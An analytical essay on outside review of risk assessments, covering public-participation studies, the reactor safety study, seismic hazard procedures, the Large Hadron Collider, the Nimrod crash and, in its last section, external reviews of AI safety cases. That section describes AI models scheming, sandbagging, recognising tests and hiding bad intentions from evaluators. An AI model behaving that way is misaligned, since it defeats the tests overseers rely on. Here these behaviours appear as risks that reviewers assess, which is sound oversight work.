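### Joining analysis to deliberation

The 1996 committee distinguished two ways of understanding a risk. *Analysis* uses rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions. *Deliberation* is any process in which people raise issues and consider them together, whether they cooperate or argue. The committee's main proposal was to join the two at every step, which it called an *analytic-deliberative process*. Scientists, officials and affected people would first discuss which harms and options to study. Analysts would then study them, and after the results were discussed, the analysts might go back to test an assumption or look at another harm.

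The proposal concerns when people take part as much as who does. Many agencies asked for comments only after doing most of the work, a practice known as "decide, announce, defend". The committee wanted agencies to presume that they should involve affected people from the start, and to look for reasons to make exceptions. By this standard, the review of a finished safety case comes late. The nurse can still point out that nobody checks the doses, but the developer has already chosen which harms to measure.

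The committee thought that routine decisions might need little participation, and that representatives could sometimes stand in for affected groups. When planners in South Florida were deciding how to restore an ecosystem, social scientists presented local groups' concerns, apparently with success. But representatives can only pass on what they know. The committee thought that affected people should take part directly when they have local knowledge that nobody else can supply. This fits the experiment in which students told to read from different perspectives found much the same defects.

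The committee admitted that the evidence behind these recommendations was thin. It found little systematic knowledge about what works in public participation, and relied mostly on case studies and its members' experience. Many of its examples lacked careful evaluation, and there was no clear definition of success. Better understanding also did not guarantee a better decision. After a long and expensive project with broad participation, a group in California proposed a way to set priorities for environmental regulation, and the governor rejected it almost immediately.

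### What 239 cases can show

Beierle sought firmer evidence on the quality of decisions. Researchers screened over 1,800 published case studies of public participation in US environmental decisions, chose 239 with enough detail, and recorded more than 100 attributes of each, such as who took part, how, and what resulted. Comparing decisions that involved stakeholders with similar decisions that did not would have been ideal, but Beierle doubted that more than a handful of such pairs could be found.

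Beierle judged the quality of outcomes by eight criteria. Four compared the decision with a likely alternative:

- whether it was more cost-effective;
- whether it left some participants better off and none worse off;
- whether participants or the authors of the case study thought it was better;
- whether it was better by some other measure, such as its scientific basis.

The other four criteria were whether stakeholders had added information, contributed to the technical analysis, come up with innovative ideas, and taken a broader view of the problem.

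The researchers could score 172 cases on at least one of these criteria, and 117 scored high, 24 medium and 31 low. Beierle concluded that there was little reason to worry that stakeholders were producing poor decisions.

A high score is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the score rested on a single criterion in 72 of the 172 cases and several of the criteria do not measure accuracy. For example, an agreement can leave every participant better off even if it relies on a bad estimate of the risk. Beierle acknowledged that some of the criteria were subjective and depended on the participants' interests.

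The criterion closest to accuracy is whether stakeholders added information that would otherwise have been missing. They did so in 49 cases, and case authors noted a failure to do so in only nine. For example, a citizens' committee in New York State pushed for better data on water quality in the Buffalo River, and researchers who studied the case credited it with improving the scientific record. The case studies contain no information either way on the other 181 cases. Stakeholders added information in about a fifth of all cases if they added nothing in those 181, and in 84% if the 58 cases with a score are typical.

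Many of these stakeholders also had technical expertise. One advisory group on siting a power plant, for example, included two physicists and a university biologist. Researchers could judge participants' technical ability in 112 cases. In about 40% of them, most participants had significant technical knowledge or training, and in about 45% at least some did. In the remaining 15%, participants had little obvious expertise. So the cases are better evidence for involving outsiders with an interest in the decision than for involving people without technical knowledge.

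Published cases may also be unusually successful. Beierle tested for this by flagging cases that authors had chosen to illustrate a success or failure, and cases written by people close to the project. Of the flagged cases, 73% scored high on outcome quality, compared with 68% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because cases chosen as failures would lower the flagged group's average and could hide inflated scores among the other flagged cases. The test also can't account for projects that nobody wrote about. Beierle argues more persuasively that few authors defined success as the quality of the decision, so even those who favoured successful projects had little reason to exaggerate it.

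Beierle and Cayford used the same 239 cases to judge participation by five goals: improving decisions, including public values, resolving conflict, building trust in institutions and educating the public. On a combined measure of success, over 90% of negotiations and mediations scored high, but less than a quarter of public meetings and hearings did. The gap was much smaller on Beierle's measure of outcome quality, where 81% of negotiations and just over half of public meetings scored high. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different scales, but it suggests that intensive negotiation does more to build trust and resolve conflict than to improve the substance of a decision.

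Beierle and Cayford also warned that intensive processes sometimes reach consensus by leaving people out or ignoring issues. A negotiation can then look successful to its participants because the people who would have objected were not invited.

### The 2008 review

The National Research Council returned to the subject in 2008, with many more studies to draw on. It concluded that participation, when done correctly, improves the quality of US agencies' environmental decisions and makes them more legitimate to the people affected, but that participation done badly can produce worse results than less participation would. The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*, the chapter that reviews the evidence, acknowledges that few studies were true experiments and that most found only a correlation between certain kinds of participation and good results. Researchers who favour participation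 may also be more likely to study it, and reviewers who favour it may be harder on negative findings.

One of the better comparisons was Langbein's study of 14 sets of Environmental Protection Agency rules, eight negotiated with interested parties and six written in the usual way. The 152 participants Langbein surveyed rated the negotiated rules and process higher on 13 of 15 points, including the quality of the scientific analysis. But these ratings are opinions, and people who enjoyed a negotiation may rate everything about it more highly. Surveying more participants would not remove this *halo effect*. Langbein also compared an outcome that didn't depend on opinion, and found that people challenged the negotiated rules in court just as often as the others.

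In a comparison of river estuaries, stakeholders in 20 estuaries with a federal programme of participatory planning reported more trust, greater fairness and more effective policies than stakeholders in 10 estuaries without it. But participants in the programme's estuaries cooperated less, on one measure. This may be because the programme attracted estuaries with harder problems, because behaviour is harder to change than attitudes, or because progress was only symbolic.

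The studies that did use random assignment rarely measured accuracy. In one experiment, Dietz, Stern and Dan asked people how much they would pay to plant trees that offset carbon emissions. Those who first discussed the question in a small group were willing to pay the same amount on average as those who didn't, but they considered more issues, and their existing attitudes affected their answers less. The National Academies panel reasonably counted this as better decision-making, but the experiment can't show that discussion made anyone more accurate, because there is no correct answer to how much someone should be willing to pay.

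In Fishkin's *deliberative polls*, randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, discuss a policy in small groups and question experts. They learn facts about the issue, and those who learn the most change their opinions the most. This shows that ordinary people can absorb technical information, as they would need to do to judge an assessment. But in these polls the public learns from experts, whereas affected people can correct an assessment only if experts learn from them.

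The 2008 panel treated breadth as one of four aspects of participation, along with how early people take part, how much time and effort they put in, and how much influence they have. Many studies don't separate these aspects, and the evidence for breadth from those that do is mixed. Leach reviewed 25 studies of participation in decisions by the US Forest Service. Ten found that broad participation contributed to success and six found that it detracted. If positive and negative findings were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would happen about 23% of the time. The evidence for a comprehensive and sustained process was stronger, with 12 studies finding that it contributed to success and none finding that it detracted.

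Bradbury's review of eight US Department of Energy sites, mostly left over from nuclear weapons production, is also ambiguous. The two sites with the most diverse participants consistently received the best ratings. But three sites where important groups had stayed away were rated slightly higher than three with moderately diverse participants. With so few sites, these differences could easily be due to something else, such as how often participants met.

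The evidence for breadth is stronger when success is measured by influence on policy. Mitchell and colleagues studied scientific assessments of global problems, such as climate change and ozone loss, and found that those with more stakeholder participation seemed to influence policy more. They argue that participation gives scientists access to local knowledge and helps users understand the findings. This could make an assessment more accurate and more useful, but an influential assessment can still be wrong, so the result doesn't show that participation improved accuracy.

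The panel also concluded that agencies don't have to sacrifice quality to gain legitimacy, partly because cases that scored well on one of Beierle and Cayford's five goals tended to score well on the others. The correlations between the goals ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, with a median of 0.46. This is good evidence against the view that legitimacy usually comes at the expense of quality. But the scores for each case came from the same published accounts, so an enthusiastic author could raise all five. Even if the correlations are accurate, they are too weak for a board to infer that an assessment is sound just because people found the process fair.

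### What makes people accept a decision

Arvai (2003) separated acceptance from accuracy more clearly in an experiment that the panel describes. Arvai gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator on a space mission. Some read that NASA had relied on experts, while others read that active public participation had counted equally with expert knowledge. The second group was significantly more supportive of the decision, of how NASA had made it and of similar missions in future.

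The generator was the same in both descriptions, so the extra support can't have come from a safer design. The two groups also ranked the risks similarly, so people don't seem to have thought that the public had made the mission safer. They apparently cared about participation for its own sake. That is a good reason to let people take part, but it also means that a developer could win support by advertising a broad review, even if the reviewers changed nothing. The 2008 report warns of a related problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, the Council stressed how much depends on who defines the questions and decides how the public takes part. If the developer does both, a broad panel may never examine the assumptions that most need checking.

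People can also trust an assessment without any public participation. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents mainly with experts from the organisations involved and takes no formal input from the public. The 1996 committee thought that the Board's analyses were widely accepted because people believed the Board did a good job of reducing risk. The committee added that one or two embarrassing decisions could quickly end this acceptance. Such trust depends on a record that people can check, which is hard to build for a hazard that has not yet caused any accidents.

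Consulting a decision's opponents sometimes gives people both a reason to trust the decision and evidence that it is right. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operator wanted to release radioactive krypton gas that had built up in the reactor building. Local people strongly opposed this and did not believe assurances that the risk was minor. The governor of Pennsylvania consulted two environmental organisations that represented the opposition, and approved the release once they were satisfied that the risk was acceptable.

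The operator would probably have called the risk minor whether or not it was. The environmental organisations had no motive to play it down, so their acceptance was better evidence, provided they understood the data well enough to tell a safe release from a dangerous one. Otherwise, their acceptance might still have calmed the public, but it would not have been evidence that the release was safe.

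## How outside review worked for reactors, earthquakes, colliders and aircraft

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which tried to calculate how often nuclear power plants would have serious accidents. A wide range of outsiders had commented on the draft, but their comments had little effect. A smaller mixed group later reviewed the final version, and the NRC then withdrew its support for part of the study.

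### The reactor study and its first reviewers

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and Commission official Saul Levine led the study itself, which took three years and cost $3 million.

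No commercial reactor had ever melted its core, so the team couldn't estimate the risk by counting accidents. Instead, it drew *event trees*, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and trace what could happen next, and *fault trees*, which start from a failure and trace back what could have caused it. It then combined the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts to calculate the probability of a core melt. The team arrived at about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, and thought its results could be wrong by a factor of five.

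The team circulated a draft in 1974 and received more than 1,800 pages of comments. Respondents to the study included the Environmental Protection Agency, a group from the American Physical Society, an industry association and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry. The review was very broad, but Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues judged it inadequate in their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

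The reviewers had too little time and struggled to follow the calculations through a document nearly a foot thick. Many of the people able to check the document worked for the reactor industry and may have been reluctant to criticise it. Serious objections also came alongside comments from people who showed no technical knowledge, and the staff became defensive towards both.

One company's reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version. In another case, critics raised a good question about whether an accident could contaminate groundwater, but nobody made the team answer it properly. The team replied that even a fairly small river fed by this water would stay well below the legal limit for radioactive strontium. Lewis and colleagues calculated from the study's own figures that the river would exceed the limit tenfold.

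### The Lewis group

After a complaint from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC set up a new review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members had a year to complete it and heard testimony from NRC staff, the industry and critics. The NRC chose them for their technical expertise and made sure that some had criticised the study, some had defended it and some had done neither.

The reviewers were less independent than this suggests. Levine, who had helped lead the study, helped Lewis write the group's terms of reference and propose its members. Three of the seven had worked together on a reactor safety review in 1975. One of them, Robert Budnitz, took a senior job at the NRC a month before the group finished. The group still criticised the study severely.

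The review found that event trees and fault trees were a sound method, but the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The worst calculation concerned the control rods that stop the chain reaction in one type of reactor. The study's team wanted to estimate how often three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred affected every rod, all three would fail once in a million times. The team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

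Lewis and colleagues saw no justification for this. The one-in-a-trillion figure was absurdly low, and the result depended heavily on how the team combined the two figures. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, which is 500 times higher than the team's result.

But a bad calculation doesn't always produce a very wrong conclusion. Operating experience suggested that the chance of the whole shutdown system failing was only four or five times the study's figure. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the true value for core melts could lie much further from the study's overall estimate than the study claimed, but they could not tell whether that estimate was too high or too low.

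Outside critics had already attacked the control rod calculation, so the group didn't need mixed membership to find the problem. The mix probably did more to make the criticism believable. A known opponent might have condemned the study even if it were sound, but its former defenders had less reason to. A footnote in the report also recorded that one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted the method could ever give high confidence in very low accident probabilities. The geneticists who wrote the 1956 radiation report had hidden such disagreements.

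The study's results depended heavily on how often plant operators make mistakes, but none of the group's seven members was an expert on human error. Few of the earlier commenters had addressed the subject either. The group asked several specialists, who thought the error estimates were well done, but it acknowledged that nobody had reviewed them in depth.

Even without such an expert, Lewis and colleagues noticed that the NRC's research and regulation neglected two important causes of accidents that the study had correctly identified: human error and small leaks of cooling water. Their complaint came six months before a small loss of coolant and operator errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

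That accident partly melted a reactor core, so it also provides a rough test of the study's estimate. By 1978, reactors of this general type had operated for about 660 reactor-years. If core melts happened once per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was about 3%. If the true rate were five times higher, at the edge of the study's range, the chance would have been 15%. The accident is some evidence that the study was too optimistic, but a single event can't show by how much.

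The NRC acted on the review two months before the accident. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement that withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared nuclear power favourably with other risks. The NRC also agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It told staff to check whether past decisions had relied on the study and to send the Lewis report to all of the study's known recipients.

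The NRC still supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing one accident sequence with another, but a senior official later recalled that the decision had a "chilling effect" on staff. Interest returned after Three Mile Island because the study had foreseen that kind of accident. A board that rejects an entire assessment because a review found serious flaws may lose the parts that were correct.

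### Review during an earthquake study

Lewis and colleagues thought the reactor study had handled some subjects badly, including earthquakes. Budnitz later chaired the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which designed a procedure for using experts to estimate how often the ground at a nuclear site will shake violently. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) set out the procedure for the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry.

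The NRC considers heavy use of expert judgement unavoidable in seismic hazard studies, because geology is complex and data are limited. But experts can disagree a great deal. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describes how two earlier expert studies produced different mean hazards, which led to the SSHAC procedure.

A mean can depend heavily on one person. If four experts put the yearly chance of violent shaking at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000, the mean is about one in 4,800. That is over 20 times the estimate four of the five gave, while the median is still one in 100,000. Replacing the fifth expert could change the mean greatly without any new evidence about earthquakes.

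The procedure has four levels, which demand increasing effort:

- At Level 1, a small team studies the existing data and models and makes an estimate.
- At Level 2, the team also contacts the people who produced the data or who favour particular models.
- At Level 3, the team brings these people together in a series of workshops, where they present their models and challenge one another.
- At Level 4, several experts or teams each make their own evaluation, and a facilitator combines them.

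At every level, the final estimate has to represent the *centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations*. The centre is the middle of the distribution, the body is the shape of its main part, and the range covers the unusual values that the evidence still allows. Because this duty applies to interpretations rather than people, a team can't leave out a defensible model because its supporter missed the workshop, and it needn't give a model extra weight because ten people favour it. Cooke's method, by contrast, weights experts by their scores on questions with known answers.

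The procedure also separates *proponents*, who argue for their own models, from *evaluators*, who must consider all the models impartially and decide how much weight each deserves. A scientist can take both roles at different times, but must make clear which one applies. This lets a study include people with strong views without letting them decide how much those views count.

At Levels 3 and 4, a *participatory peer review panel* follows the study from the beginning. Its members attend the workshops and check the technical work and whether the team follows the procedure. If they notice a missing model early, the team still has time to add it. Reviewers of the reactor study didn't have this chance because they received a finished draft.

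The panel's breadth is mostly technical. The panel can include geologists, engineers and statisticians with different views, but it isn't supposed to represent people who live near the plant. Its usefulness also depends on what the study covers. Rodriguez-Marek and Ake, in *Documentation Report for SSHAC Level 2*, describe a trial in which a team applied the procedure to *site response*, the way local soil and rock change the shaking that reaches the surface. At two example sites, some of the uncertainty about site response was at least as large as the uncertainty about the earthquakes and the ground motion they cause. A panel could examine those two subjects perfectly and still miss much of the uncertainty if the study left out site response.

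### Whether higher levels are more accurate

*Use of the SSHAC methodology within regulated environments* (Bommer and Coppersmith, 2012) says that Levels 3 and 4 assure regulators that a study has considered all the models the technical community has proposed and properly quantified the uncertainty. This is a claim about thoroughness by two people who helped develop the procedure. Coppersmith sat on the original committee, and both later helped write the NRC's guidance.

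It is much harder to show that higher-level studies are more accurate, because the events they assess are so rare. Suppose studies of 30 separate sites each identify a level of shaking that should occur once in 10,000 years. If all the studies are right, there is an 86% chance that none of the sites will experience it in the next 50 years. If the true danger is ten times greater at every site, the chance is still 22%. Fifty years without such shaking would be only about four times as likely if the studies were right as if they had understated the danger tenfold, and comparing 15 higher-level studies with 15 lower-level ones would be even less informative.

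Researchers can more easily compare the uncertainty that different studies report. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (2026) examines 30 site studies for correlations between their uncertainty and their other characteristics. Such comparisons can show whether some studies report wider ranges, but a wider range isn't necessarily better, since a team can always include the true value by reporting a range too wide to be useful.

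The evidence therefore doesn't establish that higher levels give better hazard estimates. They do produce a clearer record of which models a team considered and why it weighted them as it did, which makes mistakes easier for later reviewers to find. Higher levels are also expensive, and a National Academies panel that reviewed the procedure expected organisations to use the full version only for major critical facilities. Even an outside review of a review procedure can leave a basic choice unexamined. The panel accepted the committee's decision not to discuss methods that don't use probabilities, because comparing the two approaches was outside the committee's remit.

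### Safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator near Geneva that makes protons collide at very high energies. Before it started in 2008, critics feared that it could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how physicists' reasons for calling such experiments safe changed:

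- In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001, two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider could.
- In 2003, a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, said that any such black hole would quickly evaporate by *Hawking radiation*, a process nobody had observed.
- In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned whether this happens.
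- In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that dangerous black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

CERN's final safety report relied on the 2008 argument. According to Johnson, all five of the report's authors, including Mangano, worked in CERN's Theory Division. Giddings did not work for CERN but was expecting a visiting position there. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a standing body of scientists, then reviewed the report.

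The conclusion became stronger as it passed from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". The report found "no conceivable danger", and the committee said it had provided "proof" that the collider was safe. The committee expressed more confidence than Giddings and Mangano had, whereas a critical review usually lowers confidence.

Johnson's main complaint is that there may have been no disinterested experts. By CERN's count, half of the world's particle physicists do research there, and Johnson describes the other half as an extended network of their friends and acquaintances. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the safety reports, called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

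Ellis was confident because natural cosmic rays regularly cause collisions with more energy than the collider's, and the Earth and stars are still here. Ellis may well have been right. But if reviewers would have declared the collider safe whatever they found, their agreement adds nothing to the cosmic ray argument.

Johnson probably overstates how closed the field was. The two teams that undermined the 1999 assurance were theoretical physicists, and the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga published an argument that the risk remained. Giddings and Mangano responded to some of Plaga's points but not all. The collider had critics who understood the subject. Longino's norm of uptake would require answering them in full, but no procedure made anyone do so.

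The collider's years of running without a disaster are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Giddings and Mangano estimated that if space has one extra dimension, a stable black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, whose work Johnson draws on, point out that an expert's calculated probability applies only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

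P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument).

Suppose experts calculate that an experiment has a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of causing disaster. If there is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is, the total probability is about one in 100 million. This is still small, but it is 10³² times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. A review that reduced the chance of a flawed argument from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total by about 90%, while a more precise calculation would barely change it.

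Mangano said in a talk that a particular star would have had a less than one in 10⁴⁰ chance of surviving if the collider could make dangerous black holes. This is one step in the safety argument, and it depends on the physics in the other steps being right.

Nobody knows how likely a flaw in the collider argument was. Johnson borrows error rates from other fields. As many as one in 100 life-science articles may contain errors that justify retraction, and one in ten articles in two leading journals had flawed statistics. These rates are poor guides to a physics paper that many people examined because the stakes were high. An error also doesn't always reverse a conclusion, and even a worthless safety argument wouldn't make the collider dangerous. But the possibility of a flaw still matters for any assessment that claims an extremely small risk, because reviewers would have to be almost infallible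 to justify that much confidence in the argument.

Several reviews can miss the same defect, as happened during the collider's construction. In 2007, one of its magnets broke apart during a test because of a design defect. The director of Fermilab, the US laboratory that built the magnet, said that the designers had missed a very simple balance of forces, and that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too. If each review had independently had a 70% chance of catching the defect, the chance of all four missing it would have been less than 1%. More likely, the reviewers all made the same assumption or didn't check those forces.

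The philosophers' contribution better shows how broad review can help. They saw that a tiny calculated probability can't be more reliable than the argument behind it, and they didn't need to know more particle physics than CERN's staff to see this. But only people who understood the physics could say which step of the argument was most likely to be wrong.

### The adviser on the Nimrod safety case

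On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. Modifications over several decades had brought fuel and hot ducts dangerously close together.

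The Nimrod's safety case should have exposed this hazard. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote it between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Three organisations had therefore nominally examined the aircraft's safety.

According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry. QinetiQ did not read BAE Systems' reports or otherwise check its work, and sent an inadequately briefed person to an important meeting. It still accepted the result. The people involved tended to assume the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

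QinetiQ's failure had little to do with a lack of knowledge, since a reader can notice that many hazards are still open without being an expert on fuel systems. In the flaw-finding model, a reviewer who doesn't read the document has a catch rate of zero. Ten such reviewers from ten professions would catch no more, but their names on the report could make a board more confident.

Haddon-Cave's review after the accident was much more searching because he could question the people involved and trace the history of each decision. But he already knew that fuel had met a hot duct, so his task was much easier than that of a reviewer choosing between hundreds of possible hazards. His success therefore doesn't show that a similar team would have found the hazard before the accident.

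### Comparing the reviews

Outsiders with varied knowledge found real problems in the reactor study, but their objections had little effect until Congress complained and the NRC set up the Lewis group, which had time, heard testimony and had to report. The first reviewers had a wider range of knowledge, but the Lewis group had more influence because it could question the people responsible and because the NRC had to respond to a single report instead of 1,800 pages of comments.

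The collider reviewers knew the physics well but were not independent enough, and it is hard to find reviewers who are both competent and independent when nearly everyone who understands a subject wants the experiment to go ahead. One solution is to divide the work, so that astronomers with no stake in the collider check the claims about stars and risk specialists check how the probabilities are combined. CERN could also have paid a few particle physicists to look for the strongest objection and publish it, much as the earthquake procedure gives proponents a recognised role. Even friends of the experimenters can do this well if their job is to make the objection convincing.

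The Lewis group acknowledged that its review of human error was shallow, so experts from another field would have been most useful there. In the Nimrod case, having an adviser who did the work mattered more than adding another field. Asking for a "broader review" in both cases would have solved only the first problem.

### What famous cases can support

These examples are well known partly because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often outside review succeeds. Suppose outside advisers examine 1,000 flawed safety cases and catch the flaw in 900. Ten of the remaining 100 later lead to accidents, and each accident leads to a public inquiry. All ten inquiries will find that an adviser missed the hazard. If advisers had caught only 100 of the flaws, there would be more accidents, but every inquiry would still find the same thing. Estimating how often advisers catch flaws would also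 require counting the cases that never led to accidents.

The Lewis review has the opposite problem, because people remember it for finding so many faults. A group that spent a year reviewing a sound study and found no faults would probably have attracted little attention.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. The Nimrod case shows that appointing an outside adviser doesn't always make a safety case more credible, and the Lewis review shows that a mixed group can agree on serious criticism despite its ties to the regulator. A board can also draw specific questions from these cases, such as whether the reviewers read the whole document and whether anyone answered their objections. But the cases can't show how many more flaws a broad panel finds than a narrow one of the same size.

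The reactor study comes closest to allowing that comparison, because the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) also reviewed it. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reports that the Institute covered essentially the same issues as the Lewis group, but in greater detail, and that the two reviews generally agreed. They differed on failures of the emergency shutdown system and on whether the study's figures were too high or too low. The Institute thought the study had most likely overstated the risk, and that if it had understated the risk, it had done so by a factor of less than four. The Lewis group declined to say which way the study was wrong.

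If this account is right, the wider group added little to the list of problems but was less confident that the problems didn't matter. But the Institute was judging its own work, and one of its directors sat on the Lewis group, so the two reviews were not independent.

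## Outside reviews of AI risk assessments since 2025

The Lewis group had a year, heard witnesses and received a response from the regulator. Outside reviewers of AI risk assessments have usually had weeks or months, and the developer decides what they see and whether to respond. A few reviewers have published enough detail to show which flaws they found, what kind of knowledge they used and what the developer changed.

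### Six reviewers and a safety case from Google DeepMind

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, or knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Google DeepMind tested for both abilities and concluded from the model's poor results that it lacked the necessary combination.

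*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outsiders reviewed the safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. Between them, the six knew about safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, although some had never worked on a safety case. Each reviewer read the document alone and listed concerns before the group discussed it. This order guards against the convergence that Lorenz and colleagues observed when people saw each other's estimates.

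Several of the main findings came from applying the usual expectations of safety engineering. Safety engineers expect a safety case to define the harm it rules out, but the safety case under review did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Safety engineers also expect a *system model*, a description of exactly what the argument covers. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run Search, Android and Chrome. The same fault in the model could do far more damage with the wider deployment.

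The reviewers then disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled. The reviewers looked for cases of people causing severe harm under ordinary oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone could change an important system and the usual checks failed, so nobody had to hide anything.

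Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for a severe failure, so only the CrowdStrike failure met it. Both failures were accidents, whereas the safety case concerns a system that pursues its own aims. But one good counter-example refutes a claim that something can't happen, and checks that miss an honest mistake may also miss sabotage that looks like one. Google DeepMind had supported the claim with little more than a short analogy between AI systems and employees.

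Other findings required knowledge of machine learning. Google DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The situational awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent than one would assume from their number. The reviewers judged that the stealth results moderately supported the claim that the model was less stealthy than top humans on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that this would hold in real use. They graded the evidence on situational awareness the same way.

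This evidence fits the idea that varied reviewers notice different problems, but doesn't establish it. The reviewers present their main conclusions as a team, so readers can't tell what six machine-learning specialists would have missed. A reviewer doesn't need engineering training to remember the CrowdStrike failure, so a narrower team might have thought of it too.

Some of the gaps may be in what Google DeepMind published rather than in its safety work. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. With closer contact with the company, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their time working out how the system might cause harm.

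### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests what AI models can do by themselves. It has reviewed three risk assessments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and had much better access than the DeepMind reviewers did.

The first assessment concerned *sabotage*, the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and other private evidence. The reviewers could also ask Apollo Research, another evaluator, about its tests of an early version of the model. They had Anthropic respond in writing to a list of assumptions and wanted to check the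 answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. They interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers.

One item on the list concerned the reasoning that Claude models can write out before they answer. Anthropic relied partly on this text to detect bad intentions, but if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the text becomes less reliable evidence of its intentions. Anthropic first said the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

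No reader of the public report could have discovered this, whatever their profession. The reviewers had to understand machine learning well enough to know which assumption mattered, and Anthropic had to check its own records. A broader panel without the reviewers' access might not have asked about the assumption, and if it had, it would have had to take the original answer on trust.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appear. One significant issue that remained was that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave differently, which would make Anthropic's tests of its intentions less informative. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

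The second assessment was about Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read all five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they had two major objections. The model might recognise when its intentions were being tested, and there was little evidence for an upper limit on what it could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence for such a limit was a small survey of its employees. METR's verdict was "uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from Anthropic's tests.

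Some of Anthropic's private answers led the reviewers to drop an objection or treat it as less serious. Anthropic also told METR that one experiment, which tested how well the model could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

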